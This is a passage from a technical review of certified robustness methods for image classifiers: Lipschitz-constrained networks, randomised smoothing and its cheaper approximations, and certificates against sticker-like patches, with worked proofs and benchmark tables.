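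A Lipschitz constant of 1 makes the certificates correct but does not make them large. Leino and colleagues therefore add an artificial class during training, whose score is the runner-up's plus √2 · L · ε, where L is the Lipschitz constant. If the true class scores higher than the artificial class, the image is correctly classified and certified at ε, so training the network to score the true class highest directly raises its certified accuracy.

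### Why attention does not fit

Transformers, the architecture behind most very large models, have no constant that limits how fast their outputs can change. A vision transformer represents each small square of the image as a list of numbers called a token. Its attention layers replace each token with a weighted average of all the tokens, and the weights depend on products of tokens.

The output of self-attention can change arbitrarily fast even with three tokens of one number each, x, s and −s. The output for the first token is an average of the three, with weights proportional to e^(x·x), e^(x·s) and e^(−x·s). At x = 0 the weights are equal and the average is 0. A slight increase in x shifts weight from −s to s, and the average changes at a rate of (1 + 2s²)/3. This rate is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100, so no single L covers all inputs. In *The Lipschitz Constant of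 Self-Attention*, Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved that dot-product self-attention has no such L in any ℓp norm with p of at least 1.

Pixel values are limited, so a finite constant exists for real images. But the bounds that Luo and colleagues collect grow with the number of tokens and the size of the input. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) proves that the core attention step has constant 1 if its inputs all have length 1, but not otherwise. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, nobody has yet certified a transformer at radii comparable to those certified for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image.

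### LipNeXt

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses the transformer's general layout but exchanges information between positions in a much simpler way. Each channel holds one number for every position in the image. At each layer, LipNeXt shifts a sixteenth of its channels one position to the left, and the same number to the right, up and down. Values that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite one, so the shift only reorders numbers and preserves every distance. The team proves that a filter applied to a single channel with this wrap-around preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with the sign reversed.

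Orthogonal matrices mix the channels before and after the shift, and the activation function then takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. Removing the shift reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting every channel reduced it to 79.0%, perhaps because the network then loses information about position.

LipNeXt's optimiser keeps the matrices orthogonal by moving from one orthogonal matrix to another:

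W ← W · exp(A), with exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

A is skew-symmetric (Aᵀ = −A), which makes exp(A) orthogonal. In two dimensions, A has zeros on the diagonal and −t and t elsewhere, and exp(A) is a rotation by the angle t. The full series for exp(A) takes a lot of computation for large matrices, but training steps are small, so Hu and colleagues usually stop after A², A³ or A⁴, depending on the size of A. For t = 0.03, stopping after A² lengthens a vector by one part in ten million. A hundred thousand such steps would lengthen it by 1%, so the optimiser replaces W with the nearest orthogonal matrix after each pass through the training data.

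On CIFAR-10, without extra training images, the results were as follows. The last three columns give certified accuracy at each ℓ2 radius.

| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL (2022) | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL (2023) | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
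| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, small | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, large | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

The small LipNeXt matches BRONet's clean accuracy, and its certified accuracy is 3.4 points higher at the largest radius. AOL and SLL still do better at that radius, but they misclassify many more unaltered images. Quadrupling LipNeXt's size raised certified accuracy at the smallest radius and lowered it at the other two, which the team attributes to overfitting on a small dataset. With artificially generated training images, a version with 512 million parameters reached a clean accuracy of 92.7% and certified accuracies of 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8%. BRONet's method with such images reached a clean accuracy of 87.2% and a certified accuracy of 54.5% at radius 108/255, so most of the improvement is in clean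 accuracy and at small radii.

ImageNet is where earlier Lipschitz networks did worst. Hu and colleagues trained separate models for two radii, again without generated images:

| Model | Parameters | ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 36/255 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
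| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The gain at radius 1 is large, although at 22.4% more than three quarters of the images still lack a correct and certified label. The gain at 36/255 is less impressive than it looks, because BRONet trained with generated images reached 40.7%, half a point behind a LipNeXt with over twenty times as many parameters. Greater width does help. On a subset of 400 classes, making the layers four times wider raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, whereas increasing the depth from 32 to 128 layers added only 0.6 points.

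### What limits further gains

More training data helps, but with diminishing returns. *Lipschitz Thinking* cites a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set added about 5% in certified accuracy, so each further gain of that size needs twice as many additional images as the last. The review also identifies no optimiser that keeps a convolution filter's Lipschitz constant at 1, as LipNeXt's does for matrices. LipNeXt avoids the problem by not learning any filters.

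Some published certificates have been wrong because the software underestimated L. Power iteration, the usual method for finding a largest singular value, approaches that value from below. If it stops at 0.8 when the true value is 1, a lead of 0.6 appears to certify a radius of 0.53 instead of 0.424. Because of flaws in the software for Leino and colleagues' method, one model received certificates for 98.42% of MNIST test digits at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that distance. Gram iteration avoids the underestimate because it approaches the value from above.

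Rounding is harder to handle, because it can move the scores of two images apart by a fixed amount however close the images are, so a network running on rounded numbers has no Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* reports false certificates for three normally trained networks, but only at radii of about two millionths or less. A search found none among the test images at the usual radii. An attacker who controls the weights can do more damage. Adding a huge constant inside a CIFAR-10 network and subtracting its effect at the output lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, and the search then found 370 false certificates, 7.9% of those issued.

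To fix this, the paper bounds the rounding error separately and requires a correspondingly larger lead. The check still takes only milliseconds per image. The paper's program handles only dense ReLU networks, so it can't check LipNeXt, which is trained in a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits.

### Semantic segmentation

A segmentation network assigns a class, such as road or person, to each pixel. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (December 2025) extends the certificate to this task. Its network includes layers from *Orthogonium* (2026), a software library of orthogonal and other constant-1 layers.

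Each pixel ω has a lead m_ω and thus a radius R_ω = m_ω/(√2 · L). An attacker who wants to flip several pixels at once has to divide one limited movement of the scores among them, so any set of flipped pixels must satisfy

sum of R_ω² over the flipped pixels ≤ ε².

To find the worst case, the program sorts the pixels by radius and adds up the squared radii, smallest first, until the sum exceeds ε². Suppose ε = 0.1 and five correctly labelled pixels have radii of 0.03, 0.05, 0.07, 0.08 and 0.20. The first three squares add up to 0.0083 and the first four to 0.0147, which exceeds ε² = 0.01. At most three pixels can therefore flip, even though four have radii below 0.1. The certificate guarantees an accuracy of at least 40% on these pixels without identifying which ones stay correct.

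On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, the guaranteed pixel accuracy was 81.80% at ε = 0.1 and 77.34% at ε = 0.17. SegCertify, a method based on random noise, scored 1.3 and 7.5 points higher, respectively, but took about a minute per image instead of a tenth of a second.

These averages obscure the results for the pixels that matter most to a driver. For the class "person", the overlap between predicted and true pixels, as a share of all pixels in either group, was 47.37% without an attack. The guaranteed minimum fell to 31.76% at ε = 0.01 and to 3.83% at ε = 0.1. On images of the bowel, the certificate for ε = 0.1 guarantees only that the network misses at most 61.2% of the pixels that show a polyp. Real attacks may do less harm, because the calculation assumes that for every change in the scores within the limit, some image produces it.

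The attacker in these tests is also very weak. An ℓ2 change of 0.1 can shift at most 650 values by one brightness step each, out of more than three million in a colour image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels.

### A fast certificate for a narrow attacker

Running the network once produces both the label and the certificate, and the certificate has no probability of error. The method is therefore well suited to online certification, which must finish before the system acts on the image.

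In return, the designer has to give up standard attention and most other unrestricted layers, and can't usefully certify a network that someone else has already trained. When the segmentation team trained the same architecture with and without the restriction, the restriction lowered average overlap across classes from 64.55% to 51.80%. The restricted network's leads were still too small for useful certificates, so the team trained a separate network for certification that favoured larger leads over accuracy.

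Most of these networks also give guarantees only against ℓ2 attackers. SortNet, which had the highest certified accuracy in the earlier ℓ∞ comparison, applies the same principle to ℓ∞. On a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, even an ℓ2 radius of 1 covers ℓ∞ changes of only up to 0.66/255, and no radius in the tables above is large enough to cover a sticker.

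## Guarantees from majority votes over noisy copies of the image

A Lipschitz certificate needs a network built so that its output changes slowly as the image changes. Randomised smoothing gives almost any classifier this property by running it on many copies of the image, each with random noise added, and taking a majority vote. It needs no access to the weights and works with any architecture, including the transformers that Lipschitz methods can't yet handle.

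Let f be an ordinary classifier, the base classifier. Gaussian noise ε adds an independent, normally distributed number with standard deviation σ to every value in the image. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often to the noisy copies:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

If f labels 90% of the noisy copies "stop sign" and 6% "speed limit", g returns "stop sign", regardless of how f labels the photograph without noise. To change this answer, an attacker has to change f's label on a large share of the noisy copies. A small alteration to the photograph shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the new distribution mostly overlaps the old one. The certificate covers only g, and f may remain as easy to fool as before.

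### The theorem and the half-space behind it

Earlier researchers had proved guarantees for this kind of vote, but with radii smaller than necessary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that the vote alone can justify. If f gives the label A to noisy copies of x with a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, then

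g(x + δ) = A for all δ with ‖δ‖2 < σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.326. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16.

The proof considers the worst classifier that is consistent with p:

1. An attack δ moves the centre of the cloud from x to x + δ. All we know about f is that the images it labels A make up at least a share p of the original cloud. The worst case is the set of images that does so while making up as little as possible of the shifted cloud.
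2. At any image x′, the density of the shifted cloud divided by that of the original is exp((δᵀ(x′ − x) − ‖δ‖2²/2)/σ²). This ratio depends only on how far x′ lies from x in the direction of the attack, and it is smallest on the far side, away from the attack.
3. The worst set therefore fills up from that side until it contains a share p of the original cloud. It is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Along any single direction the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, so the boundary lies at a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from x.
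4. The attack moves the centre ‖δ‖2 closer to the boundary. The half-space then contains a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖2/σ) of the shifted cloud.
5. This share is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖2 is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

In the example, the boundary is 1.16 away. An attack of size 0.5 can reduce A's share of the vote from 99% to 91% at worst, and one of size 1.0 can reduce it to 63%. An attack of size 1.2 can reduce it to 47%, so the guarantee no longer holds.

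The half-space is a possible classifier, so nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone. For the three-pixel classifier, whose boundary is flat, the formula gives the true distance of 0.041 for every σ. Real networks have curved boundaries, and their smoothed versions may be safe beyond the certified radius.

Cohen and colleagues mention a second proof, published by others, that connects smoothing to Lipschitz constants. For any f, Φ⁻¹ of a label's share of the vote changes at a rate of at most 1/σ as the image changes. The noise therefore provides the limit on the rate of change that other designers have to build into every layer.

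A label can also win without a majority. If A's share is at least p_A and no other label's share exceeds p_B, the radius is (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). For example, shares of 45% and 10% give a radius of 0.29 at σ = 0.5. Most implementations use the simpler formula, which treats all the remaining votes as votes for a single other label.

### Estimating the vote

The theorem uses the true probability p, which nobody can compute for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their program runs f on 100 noisy copies to guess the leading label, then on 100,000 fresh copies to count how often that label appears. From this count, the program uses a standard confidence bound to calculate a lower bound on p that holds except with probability α, which they set to 0.001. If the lower bound is one half or less, the program abstains.

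Even a unanimous vote does not prove that p is 1. If the true probability is p, all n copies agree with probability pⁿ, so unanimity rules out only those values for which pⁿ is below α. The bound is therefore α^(1/n). For n = 100,000 this is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.81. At σ = 0.5 the radius can't exceed 1.91, even for a classifier that labels every image A and whose true radius is infinite. The ceiling rises very slowly with the number of copies:

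| Noisy copies, all agreeing | Lower bound on p | Largest radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99931% | 2.17 |

A smoothing certificate combines a mathematical proof with a statistical estimate. If p is at least 0.99, it is certain that no attack smaller than 1.16 changes g's label. But the conclusion that p is at least 0.99 is statistical, and an unlucky draw of noise can make it wrong. With α = 0.001, a run over 10,000 test images may produce about ten false certificates, which is why Cohen and colleagues report "approximate" certified accuracy. Using more copies brings the estimate of p closer to its true value. If 99% of the copies agree, the certified radius is about 0.99 with 1,000 copies and just under 1.15 with 100,000, compared with 1.16 if p were known to be 0.99.

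The error rate of 0.001 also depends on the attacker being unable to predict the noise. In the threat model of Zargarbashi and colleagues, the attacker knows the weights and the defence but not the random numbers, because the system draws new ones for every query. An attacker who knew them in advance could search for an image on which the majority vote with that particular noise is wrong. This is an exception to the rule that an attacker's knowledge hardly matters for a certificate.

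A running system can't compute g exactly either, so it answers from a sample. The prediction program of Cohen and colleagues abstains unless one label is clearly ahead, and returns a label other than g's with probability at most α. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of the images when it used 100 copies and on 1% when it used 10,000. An attacker just inside the certified radius can push the vote close to even and make abstention common. The theorem guarantees that g still returns the certified label there, but the running system is guaranteed only to return that label or abstain, except with probability at most α. To make abstention rarer, a designer can certify a smaller radius within which the lead stays large. In the worked example, A keeps at least 91% of the vote against attacks of up to 0.5.

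### Choosing the amount of noise

For a given p, doubling σ doubles the radius. But more noise also hides more of the picture, so f makes more mistakes and p falls. Cohen and colleagues trained several classifiers on ImageNet and compared them at ℓ2 radii of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. The table lists each σ with the radii at which it did best:

| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy where this σ did best |
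|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at radius 1, 19% at radius 2 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at radius 3 |

The tests used 500 photographs, so each figure has a standard error of up to about two points. Even so, these 2019 results at radius 1 are well above those of the largest LipNeXt, which certified 22.4% at a clean accuracy of 41.0%. LipNeXt's certificates have no probability of error and take a single run of the network, whereas each of the 2019 certificates took 110 seconds on a graphics card.

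The noise is far larger than the attacks it protects against. On a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, noise with σ = 0.5 has an ℓ2 size of about 0.5 × √150,528 ≈ 194, compared with a certified radius of 1.16. A network trained only on clean images labels these noisy copies badly. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. Smoothing gave a correct, certified label to 63.4% of the images when the base network had been trained on noisy images, and to 8.4% when it had not. The theorem holds for any base classifier, but its radii are useful only if that classifier labels noisy images well.

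Denoised smoothing avoids the special training by cleaning each noisy copy before passing it to an ordinary classifier. The best denoisers so far are diffusion models, which are image generators trained to remove Gaussian noise. Since the theorem assumes nothing about f, the denoiser and classifier together can serve as f without changing the guarantee. Wrong details added by the denoiser can reduce the majority and shrink the radius, but the proof still holds.

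*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports results for this method on ImageNet, using a diffusion model with 552 million parameters followed by a classifier with 305 million. At σ = 0.5, certified accuracy was 64.4% at radius 0.5 and 52.4% at radius 1.0, about 15 points above the 2019 figures at both radii. Some of the gain probably comes from the larger classifier. The method also requires more computation, because every noisy copy has to pass through both networks.

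### Small guarantees against ℓ∞ attackers

Smoothing with Gaussian noise protects a ball in ℓ2, which on large images gives very little protection against an attacker who may shift every value slightly. By the conversion given earlier, a radius R covers shifts of only R/√d in an image with d values. On a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the worked example's radius of 1.16 covers shifts of 1.16/388 = 0.003, or about three quarters of one brightness step. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the same radius covers 5.3 steps.

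No analysis of the same vote can give an ℓ∞ guarantee larger than R/√d. Cohen and colleagues prove that for every perturbation δ with ℓ2 norm larger than R, some base classifier produces exactly the observed vote and still lets δ change the smoothed label. One such δ shifts every value by slightly more than R/√d. A better ℓ∞ guarantee would need more information about the network or a different kind of noise. Lin and colleagues, who also tried ℓ∞ certificates, describe the radii as inherently small.

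Adding more noise helps little. Covering the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 on such a photograph requires an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. With 100,000 copies the guaranteed radius is at most 3.81σ, so σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each block of 4 × 4 pixels turns a 224 × 224 image into a 56 × 56 one and reduces the noise to a quarter, so the larger image can tolerate a σ about four times as high. Its ℓ2 radius can then be four times as large, but √d is also four times as large, so the ℓ∞ radius is unchanged.

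Gaussian smoothing doesn't cover stickers either. The next section describes smoothing adapted to patches.

### A noise level for each image

The best σ differs from one image to the next, but letting the system choose σ based on the image invalidates the proof if done carelessly. The theorem compares two votes taken with the same σ, and an attacker who alters the image might also change which σ the system chooses.

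Sun and colleagues repair this by certifying the choice of noise level σ. One smoothed classifier picks σ from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and its pick can't change within a radius R_σ. A second smoothed classifier labels the image using that σ and has its own radius R_c. Within the smaller of the two radii, both σ and the label stay the same. Each certificate may fail with probability α/2, so the combination fails with probability at most α. The team's proofs have also passed the proof checker Lean.

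The guarantee still holds for each image separately, with the same error probability of 0.001. Splitting α barely reduces the largest possible radius, which falls from 1.60 to 1.59 with 10,000 unanimous copies at σ = 0.5. The main drawbacks are that a small R_σ can reduce the final radius and that certification took 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 14.1.

The reported gains, of 8.6% to 17.1% on ImageNet at radii from 0.5 to 1.5, are relative improvements over Multiscale, an earlier method that also adapts the noise to the image. Compared with a well-chosen fixed σ, the method does worse. The table lists certified accuracy on ImageNet at each ℓ2 radius:

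| Noise level | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 for every image | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 for every image | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

At every radius, one of the two fixed levels beats the dual method, although only the dual method had a classifier fine-tuned for its noise. (The 0% at radius 2.0 is due to the sampling ceiling, since 10,000 copies can't certify more than 1.60 at σ = 0.5.) On CIFAR-10, the dual method overtakes the fixed levels only at large radii (6.65% against 4.89% at radius 2.0) and is well behind at radius 0.5 (45.27% against 57.02%). Its advantage is that one system gives reasonable results over a wide range of radii. A designer whose threat model already states ε can choose the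 σ that suits it.

### Cheaper certificates

*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) calculates that certifying the 50,000 ImageNet test photographs at 110 seconds each would take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics card. Several teams have tried to save time by replacing most of the sampling, and their methods have very different drawbacks.

The proxy certificates of Zargarbashi and colleagues, whose average guarantee an earlier section introduced, approve a label if the network's confidence on one noisy copy of the image exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the team runs the full smoothing certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images. Only images that fail this certificate can be falsely approved, so the threshold has to be high enough that the proxy rarely approves them.

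An attacker could also try to raise the chance of approval. But that chance is itself an average over Gaussian noise, so the half-space formula limits how fast it can grow. To guarantee a false-approval rate of at most 5% against ℓ2 attacks of 0.14 at σ = 0.5, the team calibrates on clean images to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.14/0.5) ≈ 2.7%.

At radius 0.5 the target rate is 0.4%, and at 0.75 it is 0.08%. The calibration rule adds one imaginary false approval to the count as a precaution, so the lowest rate it can establish with 500 images is 1 in 501, or 0.2%. The target at 0.75 is below that limit, so the standard version reports no result there. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the standard version's certified accuracy was 48.5% at radius 0.14 and 28.0% at radius 0.5, compared with 56.1% and 47.6% for full smoothing.

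The proxy still protects against the worst attack on each image, but it no longer gives a guarantee for each individual image. The 5% is also a share of all inputs, so if the proxy approves 56% of them, up to 9% of the approved labels could be ones that an attacker changed. The measured rate at radius 0.14 was lower, at 2.3% of all inputs. A system can send the images that the proxy rejects to the full certificate. This combination approved 72% of the images and averaged 829 runs per image instead of 2,000, but its guarantee still holds only on average.

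RRISE moves the sampling to the training stage. Park and colleagues label every training image with the votes of up to 10,000 noisy copies and train a second network, the surrogate, to predict the vote shares from the clean image. They compare its predictions with real votes on held-out images and choose a safety margin c that covers most of its overestimates. If the surrogate predicts a top share of q for a new image, the radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(q − c). With σ = 0.25, q = 0.90 and c = 0.05, a single run of the surrogate gives a radius of 0.26.

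On CIFAR-10, 70.26% of images received a correct label and a positive certified radius with the surrogate, compared with 70.88% with 10,000 noisy copies per image. The gap was below one percentage point on all four datasets tested. Preparing the CIFAR-10 surrogate took 500 million runs of the base network, so it saves computation only after about 50,000 images have been certified.

RRISE weakens the guarantee more than these figures suggest. In the main results, the bound on the vote share may be wrong for up to 25% of images. The comparison with sampling is fair because the team allowed sampling the same error rate, but that rate is 250 times the 0.001 that Cohen and colleagues used. The guarantee also assumes that new images come from the same source as the held-out ones, which is not true of an image that an attacker has altered. The surrogate is an ordinary network, so a small change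 to the image might make it output a large q. A system that certifies images as they arrive therefore loses the protection that the proxy certificates retain.

The theorem guarantees only that the label of the smoothed classifier g stays constant within the radius. The surrogate agrees with g at the certified image, with the stated probability, but there is no proof that it still agrees after an attack. To benefit from the certificate, the running system would have to take the vote instead of relying on the surrogate.

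Lin and colleagues replace the noisy copies with a calculation. Their method runs the network once and uses its gradients to estimate how noise in the image would affect the scores. It approximates the result with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities, and takes the majority vote over 100,000 draws from it. This reduced certification time from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, and from 691 to 1.4 seconds for a small network on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer.

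The method keeps the formula for the radius but not the proof that its input is valid. The confidence bound covers only the error of drawing from the Dirichlet distribution, not the distance between this distribution and the real vote. The paper bounds the distance between the Dirichlet distribution and the one it replaces, but only when the scores vary little, and it doesn't subtract that distance from p. The confidence bound also doesn't cover the gradient estimate. That estimate assumes small noise, but on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 the noise has an ℓ2 size of about 28.

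The paper's own results show that the difference matters. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, the method certified correct labels for 85.4% of the images, while counting 100,000 real noisy copies certified 8.4%. Both figures are supposed to describe the same vote, and a direct count of that size is accurate to about half a percentage point. So for at least 77% of the images, the correct label had no clear majority among the real copies, and the theorem gives no radius. The theorem doesn't cover the method's own approximate classifier either, because it applies only to true averages over Gaussian noise. Lin and colleagues state that their method preserves formal guarantees, but its radii are estimates until someone bounds the whole approximation error and subtracts it from p.

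## Guarantees against stickers and other patches

A sticker can turn black pixels white, a far larger change than any certificate described so far allows. Proofs against patches rely instead on the attacker being able to change only one small region of the image.

As before, S(x) contains every image that the attacker can make by filling one permitted region of x with arbitrary pixels. R now stands for the list of permitted regions, and M for the defender's masks. In the usual test, R contains every 32 × 32 pixel square in a 224 × 224 photograph, and each square covers 2% of the picture. The attacker knows the weights and the defence, and chooses the patch's position and content.

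### Votes over strips

Smoothing also works against patches if narrow strips of the image replace the noisy copies. A classifier labels each strip separately, and the most common label becomes the prediction. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATCHCURE*, trace the use of strips to a 2020 method called de-randomised smoothing.

Suppose there are 224 vertical strips, each 19 pixels wide and starting at a different column, wrapping around at the right edge. A patch 32 pixels wide touches at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of them. The attacker can switch at most 50 votes from the leading label to a rival, which cuts the lead by at most 100. An image therefore keeps its label if that label leads by more than 100 votes. The count involves no random sampling, so the certificate has no probability of error.

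A narrow strip shows little of the object, which limits accuracy. On ImageNet, the 2020 method had a clean accuracy of only 44.4% and certified 14.0% of the images.

### Double masking

In *PatchCleanser*, Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) instead let the classifier see nearly the whole picture and try to hide the patch. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the method needs a covering set of masks, in which, for every region in R, at least one mask hides the entire region.

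A 32-pixel patch has 37,249 possible positions, but a somewhat larger mask can cover many of them. For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k mask positions along each axis, the step s between masks and the mask width w are

s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉ and w = p + s − 1,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, the step is 33 pixels and the masks are 64 pixels wide. A mask over columns 0 to 63 covers every patch that starts between columns 0 and 32. The next mask, over columns 33 to 96, covers those that start between columns 33 and 65, and so on. Six positions along each axis give 36 masks, each hiding 8% of the picture.

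Write x∖m for the image x with the pixels under mask m blanked out, and let F be any ordinary classifier. The program chooses a label as follows:

1. It classifies the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the labels agree, it returns that label.
2. Otherwise it looks at each mask whose label differs from the most common one. It keeps that mask in place and adds every mask in the set as a second one. If all the doubly masked images get the same label as the singly masked one, it returns that label.
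3. If no mask passes this test, it returns the most common label.

Suppose a sticker on a stop sign makes F output "speed limit". With 34 of the 36 masks, enough of the sticker remains visible that the label is still "speed limit". One mask covers the sticker and gives "stop", and another hides part of the sign and gives "yield". When the program adds second masks to the "yield" image, one of them covers the sticker and the label changes to "stop", so the program discards "yield". In the "stop" image, the sticker is already covered, so a second mask only hides a little more of an ordinary stop sign. All 36 labels are "stop", and the program returns "stop" even though 35 of the original 36 labels were wrong.

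### Why no permitted patch can change the label

The theorem has two conditions. The masks must cover every region in R, and F must label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks:

F(x∖m₀∖m₁) = y for all m₀ and m₁ in M.

A pair may use the same mask twice, so the condition also covers single masks. If both conditions hold, the program returns y for every image in S(x).

To prove this, take any patched image x′ in S(x) and a mask m* that covers its patch. Outside the patch, x′ and x are identical, so x′∖m* = x∖m*. The program can finish in three ways:

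1. It finds that all the singly masked images agree. One of them is x′∖m*, which is the same as x∖m* and therefore gets the label y. The label they agree on must be y.
2. It returns the label of a mask m that passed the second round. One of the second masks was m*, and x′∖m∖m* = x∖m∖m*, which F labels y. All the labels in that round were the same, so the returned label is y.
3. It falls back on the most common label. If that label were not y, m* would be one of the masks the program tested in the second round. Every image in that test is x′∖m*∖m = x∖m*∖m, which F labels y, so m* would have passed and the program would not have reached this step. The most common label must therefore be y.

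The argument holds regardless of what the patch looks like or how the attacker found it. Certifying an image requires running the network once for each pair of masks, or 36 × 37/2 = 666 times, but doesn't require access to the weights.

The proof requires the attacked image x′ to match the original image x everywhere outside the mask m* (x′∖m* = x∖m*). The theorem therefore doesn't apply if a sticker casts a shadow beyond the mask or if there is faint noise elsewhere in the picture. The pair condition is also stricter than necessary, because an image fails it if two masks together hide the object, even when no patch could fool the defence.

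### Results on ImageNet

In 2021, double masking with a vision transformer reached a clean accuracy of 83.9% and a certified accuracy of 62.1% against a patch covering 2% of the pixels. The best earlier defence had a certified accuracy of 26.0%. The same transformer was 84.8% accurate without any defence, so double masking lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Certified training against ℓ∞ attackers lowers clean accuracy far more, because it restricts the network itself. Double masking needs only a network that recognises partly hidden objects, which good classifiers often do anyway.

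It is slow, however. PatchCURE, the method of Xiang, Wu and colleagues, reduces the cost by moving the masks inside the network. Its early layers process separate parts of the image, such as 14 vertical strips of 16 pixels each, so a 32-pixel patch can corrupt the features of at most ⌈(32 + 16 − 1)/16⌉ = 3 strips. The program runs these layers once, then applies double masking to the features and repeats only the remaining layers. In the fastest versions, what remains is little more than an average and a weighted sum. Xiang, Wu and colleagues compared the methods on one graphics card, all against a 2% patch:

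| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without defence | 83.7% | 0% | 192 |
| De-randomised smoothing | 44.4% | 14.0% | 1.5 |
| ViP (strips with a transformer) | 75.8% | 40.4% | 0.8 |
| PatchCleanser | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| PatchCURE, most robust | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |
| PatchCURE, fast | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182 |

PatchCleanser scores slightly lower here than in 2021 because the original network was trained on additional images. The fast version of PatchCURE runs almost as quickly as an undefended network but loses 14 points of certified accuracy.

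*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher certified accuracy of 75.5%, with a clean accuracy of 84.5%. It uses a single round of masks, arranged so that six of them cover any patch. If the labels for the masked images disagree and one label occurs exactly six times, the program returns that label. Otherwise it returns the most common label.

The paper's theorems prove that the masks cover every patch often enough, but not that this voting rule finds the right label. Suppose the six covering masks all give the correct label. An attacker could try to design the patch so that one more mask also gives the correct label and all the rest give the same wrong one. If this succeeds, the correct label occurs seven times, no label occurs exactly six times, and the program returns the wrong label. Such a patch may be hard to make for a real photograph, but a certificate has to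 rule it out. The claimed saving in time is also doubtful. By the paper's formula, its method uses 1,176 masks for a 2% patch, while double masking needs at most 666 runs.

The 75.5% is therefore not yet a certified accuracy in the sense used here. The highest fully proven figure seems to be the 64.9% that Lyu and colleagues cite for comparison, at a clean accuracy of 82.4%. It comes from Greedy Cutout, which improves PatchCleanser by training networks on partly hidden images.

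### Raising an alarm instead

Detecting a patch takes only one round of masking. A defence called Minority Reports returns a label if every masked image gets that label, and otherwise raises an alarm. If the clean image gets the correct label y under every single mask, no patch can make the system return a wrong label without an alarm. The image whose mask covers the patch still gets y, so the system either returns y or raises an alarm.

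This weaker guarantee is easier to prove. Minority Reports reached 74.3% certified accuracy on ImageNet, but its clean accuracy was also 74.3%, because it raises an alarm on every clean image where the masks disagree. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal found that, with a setting that kept clean accuracy near 84%, it certified about 60% of images, roughly the same share as PatchCleanser, which never raises an alarm.

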